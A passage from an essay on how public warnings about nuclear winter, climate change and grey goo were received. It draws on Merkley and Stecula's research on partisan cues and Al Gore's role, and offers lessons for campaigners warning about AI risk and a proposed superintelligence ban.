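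Revkin thinks the original idea "kind of already did the job" before other scientists revised it. Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. Gorbachev liked to praise Western peace campaigners, so he was a sympathetic source, but his remark suggests that a warning can have political effects even if its first numbers are later revised.

### Al Gore and the Republicans

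Climate change was once much less partisan in the United States than it is now. Before the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, Republican and Democratic voters held similar beliefs about climate change. In 2000, Gallup found a 14-percentage-point gap between the shares of each party's supporters who worried a great deal about it. By 2017 the gap was 49 points, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula.

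Many people blame fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks. In their book *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a decades-long campaign to make climate science look unsettled. The Marshall Institute took part, making the same demand for balance that it had made over missile defence. Its founders' dispute with Sagan thus gave later opponents of climate policy an organisation and a method.

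Merkley and Stecula accept that this campaign may have influenced Republican politicians but doubt that it reached many voters directly. They studied decades of American news about climate change, including coverage from conservative outlets such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal.

| What appeared in American climate news | How often |
|---|---|
| People or groups that denied climate change, 1984–2014 | At most 25% of articles |
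| Doubters given equal standing, or the science rejected | 8% of articles |
| Emphasis on scientific uncertainty, 1997 | Nearly 45% |
| Emphasis on scientific uncertainty, 2014 | About 10% |
| Democratic politicians, at their most prominent | More than half of stories |
| Republican politicians, in the latest years studied | Less than 10% of stories |

Republican voters therefore heard about climate change largely from Democrats. Between 90 and 100 per cent of Democratic messages supported climate science or action on emissions. Republican messages were more mixed. Fewer than 20 per cent cast doubt on the science under George W. Bush, and the share opposing either the science or measures to cut emissions did not exceed 40 per cent until Barack Obama's second term.

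Al Gore was the most prominent of these Democrats. His documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, six years after he lost a disputed presidential election. In 2007 he appeared in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and more than half of Fox News's. He probably did more than anyone to make Americans pay attention to the subject, but he was especially poorly placed to persuade many Republicans. About the time the film came out, 75 per cent of Republicans had an unfavourable view of him.

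Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested whether Democratic politicians made Republicans more sceptical about climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism and compared it with how often politicians from each party appeared in the news. Scepticism among Republicans tended to rise after Democratic politicians became more prominent. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online, Republicans who saw a Democratic politician endorse climate science gave more sceptical answers.

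The experiment makes the explanation plausible, but reading one message in an online survey is very different from being exposed to two decades of news. Democrats may also have talked most about climate change when they were proposing laws, so Republicans could have been reacting to the prospect of higher energy prices. Cohen's students followed their own party almost regardless of a policy's content, which is some independent evidence that party cues are powerful. There is more in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017), which found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but that news had no effect on their views of evolution. Many of them may have formed those views from religious teaching long before any politician mentioned evolution.

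Merkley and Stecula conclude that politicians and parties mattered far more than organised climate denial. Their evidence is stronger for the claim that Democratic messengers repelled Republicans than for the claim that the denial campaign was unimportant. If the campaign discouraged Republican politicians from supporting climate science, it deprived climate science of the advocates Republican voters were most likely to believe. Counting articles can't measure that influence, because speeches that politicians decide not to give don't appear in the news.

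Public opinion on climate change became intensely partisan even though nearly 60 per cent of relevant climate stories included a message from experts who shared the scientific consensus. The share was about 30 per cent for genetically modified crops and less than 10 per cent for nuclear power.

### Which of these problems can campaigners avoid?

A vivid image is hard to take back. Drexler rejected the idea of roaming nanobots in his letters to Smalley, and Charles said he had never used the words "grey goo", but readers remembered the robots. AI campaigners have the same trouble when newspapers illustrate their arguments with a Terminator. Nuclear winter was vivid too, but it came with temperature estimates that other scientists could recalculate and lower while still thinking the danger serious. The claim that assemblers could eat the world could only be accepted or rejected.

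Relying on one spokesman is easier to avoid, at least for a movement with several credible ones. Sagan's critics could make the debate about him because few people had heard of Turco or Toon. AI campaigners have Hinton, Bengio and many less famous researchers, so an attack on any one of them should do less damage. But journalists prefer to quote well-known people, and the most famous person to warn about AI is probably Elon Musk, whom many liberals dislike as much as Republicans disliked Gore.

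Campaigners can do little to prevent organised opposition, because it usually comes from people who stand to lose money or a favourite project. In nanotechnology, it came largely from the scientists and businesses whose support Drexler needed most. In AI, by contrast, many leading researchers and executives have endorsed the warning. But they can withdraw that endorsement, as the executives in effect did when the Future of Life Institute asked them to support a prohibition.

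Merkley and Stecula advise campaigners to find messengers within the party that is drifting away from their cause. In one study they cite, statements from Republican politicians who accepted climate science made Republican voters less likely to deny it. They also warn that attention is dangerous, because once an issue becomes important enough for politicians to fight over, the parties tend to take opposite sides and voters follow. Their advice to keep scientific questions out of politics suits vaccines better than AI, because people already accept most vaccines, while a campaign that needs a law can hardly avoid politicians.

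A cause also benefits when one party adopts it. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes. Less than three years later, a Republican Congress cut short many of its tax credits. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence could be reversed in the same way if Democrats passed it alone. Some of the climate law's benefits lasted because companies had already built some of the factories it paid for. A temporary ban on superintelligence would have fewer lasting benefits, unless researchers used the time to learn how to control such a system.

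### A discredited warning can still be right

Republicans lost confidence in climate science while scientists were becoming more certain, so American politics explains their doubts better than the science does. The theory of nuclear winter lost credibility partly for good reasons, because the first model was crude and Sagan emphasised its worst results. But hostility to Sagan was no reason to reject the theory, and later models suggest its central idea deserved serious attention.

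Grey goo was the weakest of the three warnings. Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described, and the chemists' doubts were substantial. Yet his opponents mostly stopped discussing the idea without settling whether it was possible. Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed molecular manufacturing and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do. It recommended experiments to find out, but by then few researchers wanted to be associated with the subject.
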